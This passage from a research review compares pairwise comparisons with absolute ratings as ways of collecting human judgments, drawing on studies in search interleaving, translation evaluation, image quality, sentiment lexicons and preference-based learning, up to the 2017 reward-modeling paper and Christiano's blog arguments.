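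Joachims used the method to evaluate the scoring function he had trained on clicks. About 20 people in an artificial intelligence group at the University of Dortmund used his search engine, and he trained the function on 260 of their queries. In later searches, it beat Google on 29 queries and lost on 13, with no difference or no clicks on the other 46. It also beat MSNSearch 18 to 4 and a simple combination of five search engines 21 to 9. All three differences were statistically significant, although the test treated queries from the same few people as independent.

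This way of counting clicks can be unfair. Suppose ranking A lists three pages in the order X, Y, Z and ranking B lists them as Y, Z, X. The researcher looks just far enough down both rankings to find the clicked page in one of them. A click on X then counts for A, and a click on Y or Z counts for B. If a user clicks one of the three pages at random, the click will count for B two times out of three.

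Team-draft interleaving avoids this problem by building the list the way two captains pick teams:

1. A coin toss decides which ranking picks first in each round.
2. Each ranking adds its highest result that isn't yet on the list.
3. A click counts for the ranking that picked the result.

Random clicks then favor neither ranking in the long run. *Debiased Balanced Interleaving at Amazon Search* instead keeps the older kind of merged list and corrects the bias.

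### Tests against rankings of known quality

In 2008, Radlinski, Kurup and Joachims tested whether interleaving picks the better ranking, using the search engine of a large online archive of scientific papers. They deliberately made worse versions of its ranking, so they knew in advance which versions should win. They compared two forms of interleaving with eight absolute measures of user behavior, such as the number of clicks. Each absolute measure describes how people behave with one ranking, and the researcher compares the averages for different rankings.

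*Evaluating Search Engine Relevance With Click-Based Metrics*, a chapter that extends the study, reports that none of the eight measures reliably ordered the rankings correctly with the traffic available. Both forms of interleaving gave accurate and consistent results. This is stronger evidence than agreement between judges, because the results could be checked against a known correct order.

Absolute measures can still detect a large enough change, but they need more data to detect a smaller one. In the eye-tracking study, reversing the order of Google's results moved the average click from position 2.66 to position 4.03, a statistically significant change.

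In *Comparing the Sensitivity of Information Retrieval Metrics* (2010), Radlinski and Craswell wrote that the earlier evidence for interleaving concerned large differences in quality. Engineers at a search company more often need to know whether a small change helps. In *Large-scale validation and analysis of interleaved search evaluation* (2012), Chapelle and colleagues used data from two major commercial search engines and a search engine for scientific literature to compare interleaving with conventional evaluation and with other measures of user behavior. Interleaving generally favored the same rankings as human relevance judgments and needed much less user data than absolute click measures.

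Later results from online shopping are similar. Amazon's researchers report 10 experiments in which a corrected form of interleaving was 60 times as sensitive as A/B tests, which show different versions to different groups of users. Its results also correlated highly with those of the A/B tests. Another Amazon paper, *Interleaved Online Testing in Large Scale Systems*, reports 75 online experiments with interleaving. These are the company's own figures, but they suggest that the gain in sensitivity isn't limited to academic search. Interleaving also gives dueling bandit algorithms a practical way to compare two rankings.

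### Why paired tests are more sensitive

Users of an interleaved list click on single results without knowing that there are two rankings, and the researcher compares the rankings afterwards. These findings therefore don't show that people give better answers when they compare.

Much of the extra sensitivity probably comes from testing both rankings on the same person. Some people click on five results per query and others on one, and some queries attract more clicks than others. Suppose that the number of clicks varies between users with variance h because of personal habits, and with variance e for all other reasons. If half of n users see each ranking, the difference between the two group averages has variance

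4(h + e) / n

If every user instead gives one click count for each ranking, and habit affects both counts equally, it cancels out and the variance falls to

2e / n

When h is nine times e, the first variance is 20 times the second, so the A/B test needs 20 times as many users for the same precision. Both designs use the same absolute measure, a count of clicks, and differ only in that each user in the second design provides both counts.

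Users' clicking habits cancel out here, just as a paid labeler's harshness does when the same person rates both items. Neither case requires anyone to make a comparison. In experiments by Shah and colleagues, direct comparisons still had some advantage over ratings paired in this way.

Position bias is another explanation. Results near the top get more clicks regardless of quality, and interleaving reduces this bias by giving results from both rankings similar positions in the merged list. A paid labeler who rates one page at a time doesn't see its position in a ranking, so ordinary ratings don't have this bias.

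Preferences for clicked over skipped results are closer to real comparisons, because the user has often looked at both results before choosing. But the researchers had to infer the choice from behavior and had no ratings from the same users. A direct test could use side-by-side panels, with searchers choosing between the panels on some queries and rating each list separately on others. The researcher could repeat some queries later to see which answers changed.

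## Experiments on translation, text, images, emotion and recommendation

People who rate the clarity of a sentence, the quality of a photograph or the fun of a game have less to go by than search assessors, who can judge each page against a query. Researchers in several fields have tried both comparisons and ratings on such material, and comparisons did better in most of their experiments. But the organizers of the main annual evaluation of machine translation ranked systems by comparisons for years and then went back to ratings.

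### Scales that nobody has defined

Belz and Kow (2010), in *Comparing Rating Scales and Preference Judgements in Language Evaluation*, tested the formats on computer-generated English in three pairs of experiments. In one experiment of each pair, people rated single texts for clarity and fluency. In the other, they saw two texts and moved a slider toward the better one, moving it further if their preference was stronger. The slider therefore gave more information than an ordinary pairwise comparison.

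The first pair used 30 introductions to Wikipedia articles about people. Ten systems, counting the human authors as one, had chosen how to refer to each person. Ten students rated the texts, and ten others compared each version with the human original. The second pair used offshore wind forecasts for 22 dates from 11 systems, which 22 university staff rated and 22 students compared. The third used short descriptions of furniture and faces, such as "the small blue fan", which eight systems had produced for 112 images. Eight students rated the descriptions and 28 compared them.

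In the table below, Kendall's W measures how similarly different people ranked the systems, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two columns show estimates, based on the published test statistics, of how much of the variation in judgments came from differences between the systems. For the forecasts and image descriptions, the estimates account for each preference depending on two systems.

| Texts and criterion | W, ratings | W, preferences | Due to systems, ratings | Due to systems, preferences |
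|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, clarity | 0.54 | 0.72 | 25% | 48% |
| Wikipedia, fluency | 0.76 | 0.73 | 53% | 45% |
| Forecasts, clarity | 0.50 | 0.63 | 33% | 35% |
| Forecasts, fluency | 0.53 | 0.54 | 34% | 33% |
| Image descriptions, clarity | 0.47 | 0.57 | 5% | 9% |
| Image descriptions, fluency | 0.68 | 0.65 | 12% | 16% |

In all three pairs of experiments, people agreed more on clarity when they compared texts than when they rated them, but agreement on fluency was about the same in both formats. Belz and Kow suggest that people found clarity harder to apply than fluency when rating. This is plausible, since most readers share a rough idea of what fluent English is but have no guide to how clear a text must be to get a 4.

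Preferences also showed a larger number of significant differences between systems on five of the six lines, but much of this advantage comes from having more judgments. Each forecasting system received 220 comparisons but only 44 ratings, and each system in the third pair received 784 comparisons but 112 ratings. The researchers also report that systems accounted for more of the variation in preferences than in ratings, but they measured this with F ratios, which grow with the number of judgments even if each judgment is just as noisy. The estimates in the table remove that effect, and the advantage of preferences for the forecasts almost disappears.

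Only the Wikipedia experiments had the same number of trials in both formats, 300 each. In these experiments, preferences did much better than ratings on clarity and slightly worse on fluency. The results for self-consistency were similar. When the same person judged a system repeatedly, average W on clarity was 0.69 for preferences and 0.53 for ratings, while on fluency it was 0.71 for preferences and 0.72 for ratings.

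The raters of image descriptions used a slider without numbers. Their clarity scores depended more on who was rating (9 percent of the variation) than on which system had written the description (4.8 percent). Harsh raters did not put any system at a disadvantage, because every rater judged every system equally often. Subtracting each rater's average would raise the systems' share only to 5.3 percent, so most of the noise had other sources.

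### Small differences

According to the theory of paired comparisons, comparisons should help most when two items are close in quality, and an experiment on image quality supports this. In *Comparison of four subjective methods for image quality assessment*, Mantiuk, Tomaszewska and Mantiuk (2012) made six altered versions of each of ten photographs, using three strengths of compression and three of sharpening. Seventeen people took part in each of two rating experiments and eleven in each of two comparison experiments. Everyone repeated the task three times on different days.

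In the first rating experiment, people saw an image for three seconds and graded it from "bad" to "excellent". In the second, they saw the original and an altered version one after the other and graded both. In the comparison experiments, they saw two images side by side and chose the better one, and in some of them they also marked how much better it was. A sorting procedure picked the pairs.

All four methods put the versions in nearly the same order, but some needed more judgments to tell similar versions apart. The table shows how many judgments give an 80 percent chance of detecting a typical difference between neighboring levels of compression, and how many sets of six versions most people could judge in half an hour.

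| Method | Judgments, larger difference | Judgments, smaller difference | Sets in 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate one image | 38 | 66 | 32 |
| Rate original and altered image | 27 | 36 | 17 |
| Choose the better image | 26 | 29 | 63 |
| Choose and mark how much better | 26 | 48 | 40 |

For the larger difference, choosing the better image took about two-thirds as many judgments as rating single images, and for the smaller difference it took less than half as many. Choosing was also faster, although the advantage shrank as the sets grew. With two versions per set, people could judge 170 sets by choosing and 65 by rating, but with eleven versions, only 31 and 20. Mantiuk and colleagues warn that rating single images may be more effective when differences are larger.

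Ratings did worse even though the researchers had standardized each person's scores, so differences in how people used the scale can't explain the whole gap. But raters also had a harder task, because the image disappeared before they could grade it, while comparers could look at both images for as long as they liked. The sorting procedure also filled in missing comparisons by assuming transitivity, which hides some of the contradictions people would have produced.

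Marking the size of the difference took longer and brought no measurable gain over a plain choice. The "definitely" buttons in the Microsoft search experiment had not helped either.

A study of the emotional tone of words also found that comparisons do well on small differences. In best-worst scaling, a labeler sees several items, usually four, and picks the best and the worst. With four items, these two choices settle five of the six pairs. An item's score is the share of times labelers picked it as best minus the share of times they picked it as worst.

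Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, had American crowd workers judge how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were. Twenty workers rated each term from −4 to 4. Others answered best-worst questions about 6,414 sets of four terms, with ten workers per set, so both formats produced about 64,000 answers. To measure reliability, the researchers repeatedly split the answers into two random halves, scored the terms from each half, and correlated the two rankings.

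| Terms | Number | Best-worst scaling | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All terms | 3,207 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Single words | 1,621 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Phrases with a modal verb, such as "might" | 418 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Phrases with a negation | 444 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Positive phrases with a negation | 83 | 0.79 | 0.17 |

Over the whole list, the gap is small because almost any method can separate "wonderful" from "terrible". It is huge for positive phrases with a negation, such as "nothing wrong" and "not hurt". These phrases probably have similar scores, which would lower the correlation in both formats, but only the ratings lost nearly all their reliability. Raters also disagreed more about these phrases than about the rest, so they seem to have been unsure where to place them.

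Kiritchenko and Mohammad collected the same number of answers in both formats, but they did not equalize the effort or try to measure the difference. A best-worst question has four terms to read and two choices to make, so each term came up 80 times in that format and 20 times in the ratings. Best-worst scaling reached the ratings' reliability of 0.95 with 30 percent as many answers, so it saves time if a question takes less than about 3.3 times as long as a rating. That is likely for single words, but much less likely for four web pages or four long translations.

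### Asking the same people again

The crowd workers also rated 180 of the terms twice, a few minutes to a few days apart. They changed 37 percent of their ratings, by an average of 1.27 points, and changed more of them after longer gaps, which is consistent with scale drift. The researchers ran this check only on ratings, so it doesn't show whether best-worst answers would have been more stable.

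Jones, Brun and Boyer repeated both formats in a second session, using films. *Comparisons Instead of Ratings* (2011) reports that comparisons were almost 20 percent more stable over time than ratings. The two sessions were fifteen days apart, according to *Initial Perspectives From Preferences Expressed Through Comparisons* (2011). That paper summarizes several of the group's studies of films and television series, which had more than 200 participants in all.

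This fits the idea that people's standards drift while their preferences stay the same. But a rater who becomes one star harsher in two weeks changes almost every rating and perhaps no preferences, so it would be fairer to test whether the order implied by the ratings also changed.

The two formats mostly gave the same order. When participants said they preferred one film to another, their ratings agreed in 92.5 percent of cases. When they called two films equal, they had given them the same rating only 42.7 percent of the time. Most of the cycles in people's comparisons also included at least one tie. In one experiment, fewer than half of the participants produced any cycles in a three-minute session.

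Participants said that comparisons were easier and took less effort, while ratings gave them more control. *Scoring from Comparisons and Ratings* (2026), however, lists comparisons as potentially more demanding, because people have to evaluate two items at once, and ratings as easier to collect in large numbers. Both can be right, since the effort may depend on the items. Most people already have an opinion of two famous films, but they would have to read two unfamiliar documents before comparing them.

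Yannakakis and Hallam (2011), in *Rating vs. Preference*, studied whether people's reports of their feelings stay consistent when they have two experiences in the opposite order. Seventy-six children aged 8 to 10 played 90-second versions of a game in which they stamped on virtual bugs on a floor of interactive tiles. They played each pair of versions in both orders, rated the fun of each version from 0 to 10 in half-point steps, and said after each pair which version had been more fun.

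The ratings and preferences matched in 60 of the 70 pairs without tied ratings, or 86 percent. These counts follow from the published significance test. The paper reports a mismatch rate of 16.6 percent, which is the 10 mismatches divided by the 60 matches.

Playing order affected the ratings more than the preferences. A child who reports the first game as more fun in both orders, or the second game in both orders, is responding to the order rather than the game. This happened in 48 percent of cases with ratings and 34 percent with preferences, compared with the 50 percent expected from random answers. In the ratings, children who favored the second game both times outnumbered those who favored the first by 38 percentage points, a significant difference. In the preferences, the difference was 10 points and could be due to chance.

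A second experiment, in which 36 adults played an on-screen maze game, gives weaker support. The adults reported seven feelings, including fun, frustration and anxiety. Order significantly affected ratings for four of the feelings but preferences for none of them. Over all seven combined, though, order had no significant effect on either format, and preferences contradicted each other slightly more often than ratings did (35 percent against 31 percent). In both experiments people gave their ratings first, so some may have chosen preferences that fit the ratings they had just given.

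Yannakakis, Cowie and Busso (2021) later made a broader case for comparisons in this field. In *The Ordinal Nature of Emotions*, they argue that judging a feeling relative to a reference is closer to how people represent emotions than rating it on its own.

### How translation researchers came to rank

Every year, research groups submit translations of the same texts to WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, where people judge which systems translate best. The organizers have changed the evaluation format several times.

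At first, judges rated each translated sentence from 1 to 5 for fluency and for adequacy, which is how much of the original meaning a translation keeps. In 2007 the organizers compared these ratings with a task in which judges ranked several translations of the same sentence, with ties allowed. Callison-Burch and colleagues reported a kappa between judges of 0.25 for fluency, 0.23 for adequacy and 0.37 for ranking. Judges seemed to agree much more when ranking, and the organizers made it the main method.

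The same paper also converted the ratings into inferred preferences, which raised kappa to 0.28 for fluency and 0.31 for adequacy. More than half of the apparent advantage of ranking over adequacy ratings therefore came from counting pairs instead of grades, but a modest advantage remained.

A judge usually saw the original sentence, a human translation and five machine translations, and ranked the five machine translations. Each ranking gives ten pairwise preferences. Agreement between judges stayed low in later years, and the same judge often ranked the translations differently when a sentence came up again.

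Several features of the task could explain this. Five versions of a long sentence are hard to keep in mind, and two of them may contain different kinds of mistakes, which judges had no guidance on how to weigh. Judges could also call translations equal, and the crowdsourcing experiments on search results suggest that people disagree about when to do so. A plain choice between two translations might have produced more agreement, so the poor results of this ranking task are not strong evidence against pairwise comparisons.

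### Ratings with screening and standardized scores

Graham, Baldwin and colleagues proposed returning to ratings with a new method, direct assessment. A rater sees a human translation and a machine translation, and uses a slider from 0 to 100 to show how well the machine translation expresses the meaning of the human one. The fine scale allows small distinctions and makes it hard to remember and repeat an earlier score. Belz and Kow, in *Discrete vs. continuous rating scales for language evaluation in NLP*, had already found in six experiments that continuous scales work for judging generated language and have some advantages over scales with a few grades.

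Raters use such a slider in very different ways, so Graham and colleagues standardize each score by converting it to the number of standard deviations above or below the rater's average. If one rater has an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 10, and another has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, an 80 from the first and a 70 from the second both become 1. A system's final score is the average of the standardized scores for its translations. Each rater scores translations from a mixture of systems, as standardization requires.

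Standardization can't help if a rater moves the slider at random. Graham and colleagues therefore hide test items among the 100 translations in a batch. Some are damaged copies of other translations in the batch, with a few words replaced by unrelated ones. They use a significance test to check whether the rater scored the damaged copies lower than the originals. They discard the scores of anyone who fails, and many crowd workers do. Exact repeats provide another check, because a reliable rater should give them similar scores.

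This screening doesn't require raters to agree with an expert or with each other, so a harsh rater and a generous one can both pass. In effect, the test infers a rater's preferences from their ratings, using pairs where the right answer is known.

In a 2013 study on Mechanical Turk, Graham and colleagues found that screening raised raters' agreement with themselves by up to 0.10 in kappa. Combining screening with standardization raised agreement between raters by up to 0.14. They later repeated part of the WMT evaluation, for Spanish to English and English to Spanish, using crowd workers and direct assessment. The resulting order of systems was much the same as in the official rankings, but the new method yielded more significant differences between them.

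Besides changing the format, that experiment used different workers and a different statistical analysis, and it screened out unreliable workers in a way that the official evaluation did not. Organizers could also screen workers in a comparison task by hiding damaged translations in it. The results therefore show that ratings with these safeguards can beat the older ranking task, but not that a rating is less noisy than a comparison.

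WMT tried direct assessment alongside ranking in 2016, found that the two ordered the systems similarly, and made direct assessment its official method in 2017.

The size of the evaluation also favors ratings, because a dozen systems translating 1,000 sentences produce 66,000 pairs to compare. The organizers mainly want one score per system, and averaging over hundreds of sentences removes most of the random error in single ratings. For a reliable score on a single sentence, which is harder to get, Graham and colleagues recommended averaging at least 15 ratings.

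### What translation evaluators use now

As machine translation improved, differences between the best systems shrank and crowd ratings became less convincing. Freitag and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators reassess the leading systems from the 2020 evaluation. The translators read whole documents and marked each error with its type and severity, a method called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). Their ranking differed substantially from the crowd's, and they clearly preferred human translations to machine ones.

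Screening and standardization made the crowd's ratings more consistent, but neither can make a rater notice an error. MQM deals with the undefined scale differently, by having people count specific faults and calculating the score from fixed weights. It is slow and needs trained translators. In 2024 WMT adopted a cheaper compromise called error span annotation, in which people mark the faulty parts of a translation as minor or major errors and then score the translation from 0 to 100.

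These are still absolute ratings, since the annotator judges one translation at a time. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) tested MQM with two translations side by side. Annotators agreed more with each other and marked the same error more consistently when it appeared in both translations. They also noticed subtle errors they had missed when seeing each translation alone. However, the ranking of the systems hardly changed, so showing two translations may add little for an organizer who only needs the ranking.

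## Reasons given for comparisons in preference-based learning before 2017

Around the time that translation evaluators adopted ranking, other researchers began building programs, first for computer graphics and later for robots, that learn what a person wants by showing that person examples and asking for judgments. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person compares attempts at a task, and the program learns from these comparisons instead of from a numerical reward. The 2017 reward-modeling paper built on this work, so evidence from labeling experiments could have reached its designers this way.

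Several researchers who chose comparisons pointed out that people can recognize good results that they can't define or demonstrate. This is a good reason to ask for human judgments, but someone who recognizes a good result could also rate it, so justifying comparisons in particular requires explaining what goes wrong with ratings.

### Choosing a material by eye

Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh (2007) argued for comparisons in *Active Preference Learning with Discrete Choice Data*. They wanted to help digital artists who know how a surface should look but not which settings produce that look. The settings have names like "Fresnel reflectance coefficient", and changing one alters the effect of the others. Their program shows the artist two images and asks which is better. It then updates its estimate of how much the artist would like each combination of settings, and uses the estimate to choose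 the next pair.

They considered asking for numerical ratings but expected the artist's scale to drift, citing a statistics textbook by Siegel and Castellan. They cite a 2006 economics paper by Kingsley for the claim that people are very good at comparing options, and Kendall's book on rank correlation for the claim that comparisons give more robust results with less mental effort. Their reference list also includes Thurstone and work on chess ratings and consumer choice. It includes no study of how search assessors or crowd workers label data, though most such studies did not exist yet.

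Brochu, Cora and de Freitas (2010), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions*, put the claim more strongly, writing that "preferences are often more accurate than ratings" where a task needs human judgment. They add that scales vary from user to user and that early experiences can anchor a person's scale. They also cite Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, which explains how people choose between risky options by valuing outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. The theory makes the claim about accuracy plausible, but it doesn't measure how accurately people label images in either format.

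Differences between users matter little here because the program learns from one artist at a time. Drift and anchoring could still be problems, but the mathematical model, Thurstone's Case V, does not include them. Under this model alone, comparisons are no better than ratings for ordering two images, so any advantage must come from errors that are not in the model.

The one experiment with people did not test for such errors. Five people used comparisons to find a given target among images of 38 materials, with 50 trials for each of three ways of choosing which images to show. They needed 8.6 choices on average when the program showed the image with the largest expected improvement over the current best, 17.9 when it showed the image it was most uncertain about, and 18.4 when it chose more or less at random. Someone who looked through the 38 images in random order would reach the target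 after 19.5 on average, so comparisons saved much effort only when the program chose images by expected improvement. The experiment can't show whether ratings would have done worse, because all three versions used comparisons.

### Robots with no written reward

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag addressed a different problem in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011). In swarm robotics, many small robots have to produce some behavior together, and an engineer may know what the swarm should do but be unable to write a reward for each robot or demonstrate what it should do. The researchers explain that simulation is also difficult, because the computation required grows faster than the size of the swarm and manufacturing tolerances make real robots differ from one another. They therefore had the robot demonstrate a behavior and asked an expert to rank it against earlier ones. The robot used the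 rankings to estimate how good any behavior would be, then built a new one to demonstrate.

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, improved how the robot chooses what to demonstrate so that the expert answers fewer questions. They call preference learning "allegedly less demanding" for the expert than inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a reward from demonstrations. They give no source for this claim, which compares preferences with demonstrations rather than with ratings. They cite the 2007 paper by Brochu and colleagues for its method of choosing examples, not for its argument about drift. They cite no search or crowdsourcing study that tests pairwise comparisons against absolute ratings.

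A simulated expert made the comparisons in tests of APRIL on two standard problems. In one, the program chose monthly drug doses for a cancer patient, and the expert preferred whichever treatment ended the year with the lower sum of tumor size and toxicity. In the other, a car had to climb a mountain, and the expert preferred the attempt that reached the top sooner or came closer to it. On both problems, APRIL caught up with inverse reinforcement learning after about 15 rounds, with one comparison per round. Inverse reinforcement learning needed only two rounds on the first problem and about seven on the second, but it started with an expert demonstration.

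These results show that a program can learn a good deal from a few comparisons. They can't show that comparisons are better than ratings, because the simulated expert calculated a number for each attempt. If it had reported that number, the program could have worked out every comparison and the size of every difference. Comparisons are only worth using if people make mistakes with ratings that they don't make with comparisons, and the simulated expert never made mistakes. The cancer problem did include random noise, but it affected the patient's condition, not the expert's answers.

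Their later work came closer to real use. *On-board Robot Interactive Training* tested the approach in simulation and on a small robot called the e-puck. In *Programming by Feedback* (2014), Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues had the program estimate how reliable the user's answers were. A poster for that paper divides the history of programming into ages, from written specifications in the 1970s through learning from examples in the 1990s to interactive learning in the 2010s. Under interactive learning it lists Brochu's work on visual rendering, Joachims's on information retrieval, and several robotics projects, including one by Knox, whose best-known system learned from ratings. The poster therefore distinguishes feedback from specifications and examples, but does not set comparisons against ratings.

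Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) asked for comparisons of short pieces of behavior instead of whole attempts. Short pieces should be easier to judge, since a person has less to watch and remember. Akrour and colleagues had a related idea, that an expert might dislike an attempt because of one part of it. But Wilson and colleagues also simulated the answers, so their experiments do not show how well people judge short pieces.

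In *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues (2011) wanted to let reinforcement learning programs use more kinds of feedback. Fürnkranz and colleagues developed the approach further in a 2012 journal article. In the 2011 method, the program tries each action available in a situation, follows its current strategy to the end, and ranks the actions by their outcomes. According to Akrour and colleagues, the researchers argued that ranking actions is more flexible and robust than training a classifier to separate the best actions from the rest. That argument concerns how a program should learn from its own trials, so it has no bearing on how people should label data.

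### Systems that learned from ratings

Other researchers built similar systems with absolute feedback. In TAMER, a system by Knox and Stone (2009), a person watches a program play a game such as Tetris and signals approval or disapproval. The program learns to predict these signals and chooses the action with the highest predicted approval. Its prediction function is a simple reward model fitted to ratings, although it scores individual actions rather than whole stretches of behavior.

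Ratings suit this setting because the trainer can react immediately, without waiting for a second attempt to compare with the first. But the trainer's standards may well rise as the program improves, so a move that earned approval in the first game might earn none in the tenth. This would be the kind of scale drift that worried Brochu.

Daniel and colleagues (2014) had an expert rate a robot's attempts at tasks such as grasping an object. They fitted a reward function to the ratings and had the program select which attempts the expert should rate next. Brochu's program did much the same with comparisons. Methods for learning a reward from either format therefore existed before 2017, so a lack of methods for ratings did not force designers to choose comparisons.

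### Methods that came from search

Some of the mathematics in this work came from search research. APRIL describes each attempt by the share of time the robot spends in different states. It then looks for weights on those shares that come as close as possible to scoring the better attempt in each pair at least one point higher than the other. Joachims had used the same kind of constraint in 2002 to learn from clicks on search results. Akrour and colleagues cite three later papers by Joachims and his coauthors, but these papers are about the method of calculation, not whether people judge better when they compare.

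Dueling bandits are another possible link. Yue and Joachims (2009) used them to improve a search engine while people were using it. Their algorithm makes a small random change to the current ranking function, interleaves results from the old and new versions, and adopts part of the change if the clicks favor the new version. Its only feedback is which version won, just as APRIL's is whether a new attempt beats the previous best. But the search engine's users are never asked to compare anything, so a robotics researcher could borrow the algorithm without learning how consistent paid labelers are.

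RankNet, which Burges and colleagues published in 2005, resembles a modern reward model even more closely. A neural network calculates a score for each page from the page's features, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into P, the probability that page A should rank above page B. If A should rank above B, training reduces the loss, −log P. The loss is 0.47 when A's score is half a point higher (P = 0.62) and 0.05 when it is three points higher (P = 0.95), so training raises A's score relative to B's until P is close to 1.

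The formula requires the correct order of two pages, but people don't have to compare the pages directly, because the order can come from grades. Burges and colleagues used web pages that people had graded from 1 to 5. Three pages graded 5, 3 and 3 give two pairs for training, with the first page above each of the others, and one tied pair.

A pairwise loss trains a model on differences between scores. It does not require pairwise labels, which come from people comparing items, and RankNet used such a loss without them. RankNet's influence could therefore explain why someone would train a reward model with a pairwise loss, but not why they would show people two clips at a time.

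### Later claims and a test on people

Researchers continued to argue against ratings after 2017. Li, Liao and Holz (2025), in *Efficient Visual Appearance Optimization by Learning from Prior Preferences*, write that ratings are noisy and biased by recent experiences, and that people use different scales. They also consider ratings less efficient, because one rating gives a single data point while choosing the best of several designs gives several comparisons. But this argument compares rating one design with choosing among several. Picking the best of nine designs gives the order of eight pairs, while rating all nine would give an inferred order for up to 36 pairs, depending on the number of ties.

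Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) tested the claim on people in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, which they wrote in 2022. They expected comparisons to beat single ratings, which they describe as a finding of three earlier papers by Brochu and his coauthors, so they included that test mainly to check their setup. But the user study in one of those papers, from 2007, used only comparisons. In another, which presents a tool for designing animations, users rated four animations on a three-step scale, and the program treated the ratings as preferences.

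Ou and colleagues analyzed data from 360 people, 30 for each combination of six interfaces and two tasks. In one task, people judged a program's summaries of news articles so that the program could find better settings. In the other, the program adjusted the colors of photographs. Each person worked on three articles or three photographs. They judged at least four rounds of results for each one and could then stop once satisfied, up to a limit of 20 rounds.

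One interface had a slider for rating a single result, and another showed two results and allowed ties. In the other four, people saw several results at once and rated each one, ranked them strictly, ranked them with ties allowed, or ranked them by placing them on a scale from "terrible" to "excellent".

The table shows two comparisons between ratings and preferences. In the last column, people saw several results at once in both formats, and the ranking allowed ties.

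| Measure | One rating or one pair | Several ratings or a ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Time per round, summaries | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Time per round, photographs | Ratings slower | No clear difference |
| Number of rounds | More with ratings | No clear difference |
| Satisfaction, summaries | 57 with ratings, 64 with pairs | No clear difference |
| Satisfaction, photographs | No clear difference | No clear difference |

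Pairs did better than single ratings on several measures. Ou and colleagues also report that people spent less time per item on pairs in both tasks, but they calculated this by dividing the time per round by the number of items shown. For summaries, a round took roughly as long in both formats, so dividing by two roughly halved the time per item for pairs. After the first few rounds, each pair also included the best result so far, which people had usually seen before. In the Microsoft search experiment, comparisons had a similar advantage because the preferred page stayed on the screen.

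The result on satisfaction with the summaries is unclear. Ou and colleagues first describe the difference as not significant and later as significant, and their results table gives p < 0.001. The published statistics imply that this test treated each person's three tasks as independent, which overstates the evidence. The interfaces also used different algorithms to choose what to show next. Ou and colleagues checked these algorithms in simulations, but they could still explain some of the difference in the number of rounds.

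The comparison in the last column is fairer because both interfaces show the same number of results on the screen. Ratings and rankings did not clearly differ there in time, number of rounds or satisfaction. With only 30 people per group, the study could have missed a modest difference, and the two interfaces also used different algorithms. Still, the result suggests that at least part of the advantage of pairs over single ratings comes from seeing results together.

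Ou and colleagues recommend the ranking interface with a scale from "terrible" to "excellent", which lets people both compare results and rate each one. For photographs, it scored higher than every other interface on their measures of how much people liked the results. They claim the same for summaries, but their table shows no significant difference there between this interface and the other two ranking interfaces. The measures are also not directly comparable between ratings and pairs, because they use people's own scores for ratings and the algorithm's estimates for pairs.

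## Why the 2017 reward-modeling paper used comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and game-playing programs with a reward model fitted to people's comparisons of short video clips. They knew that ratings were an alternative. They cited several systems that learned from ratings, including TAMER, and they chose clips to show people in much the same way as Daniel and colleagues had chosen robot attempts for an expert to rate.

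### Four possible explanations

The team could have arrived at comparisons in several ways, and each would leave different traces in what they wrote.

| Explanation | What we would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Direct influence: the team knew the search and crowdsourcing experiments and acted on them | Citations of those experiments, or arguments typical of them, such as agreement between labelers |
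| Indirect influence: the team followed earlier work on preference learning, which relied on those experiments | Citations of that work, which in turn cites the experiments |
| Common source: the team and the labeling researchers both drew on psychology | Citations of psychologists as evidence about how well people judge |
| Independent rediscovery: the team worked it out or noticed it for themselves | Reasons from their own thinking or experience, with no appeal to earlier tests |

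More than one of these can be true. Someone might hear that comparisons are easier, forget where they heard it, and later notice the same thing when labeling data. The six authors may also have had different reasons.

### Christiano's blog posts

Paul Christiano, the paper's first author, had already argued for comparisons in a blog post called *Optimizing with comparisons*. He probably wrote it in 2015 or early 2016, because it belongs to a series whose index page, *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, he last edited on February 2, 2016, though he could have added the post later without editing the page's text. Even so, the post almost certainly predates the 2017 experiments, because it describes the idea as something "we could already implement in practice" if necessary.

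Christiano imagines scoring each of a system's actions from 0 to 1 and says this "feels really hard". His opinion of an action depends on what the system is capable of and what else it could have done. For example, a robot that takes two steps and falls over has done well if it is on its first day of training, but badly if it has been training for a week. A rater has to decide which standard to apply, whereas someone comparing two attempts only has to pick the better one.

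He also argues that scores have to be both sensitive and consistent, and that these requirements conflict. Suppose a system goes from useless to excellent in 100 small improvements. To reward each improvement, the score has to rise by about 0.01 each time. If a rater's standards shift by 0.05 from one day to the next, the shift would hide most of these improvements. A rater who used only a few broad grades might be more consistent, but an improvement within a grade would then earn the system no extra reward.

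Christiano adds that noisy scores introduce errors that direct comparisons would avoid. This is true only if a comparison has less noise than the difference between two scores. Thurstone's Case V doesn't guarantee this, and Christiano gives no evidence for it.

The rest of Christiano's case concerns optimization. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no score can represent their preferences, so it isn't obvious what a system should optimize. He treats the comparison as a game in which two players each pick an action, and the player whose action is preferred wins. In this example, the game is rock-paper-scissors, and the best strategy is to choose each action a third of the time. He argues that the usual training methods will find such a strategy if they converge. When preferences are transitive, the best strategy is to always choose the best action, just as with scores. A system could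 therefore learn from comparisons without a scale, but this isn't evidence that people are better at comparing than at rating.

He considers human feedback the most important application. He proposes training a function to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer, then using it to train the system, which is close to the 2017 method. He expects this to work much better than predicting scores, especially early in training, when all the outputs are bad. A rater might give them all the lowest grade, and the system would then have no information about how to improve.

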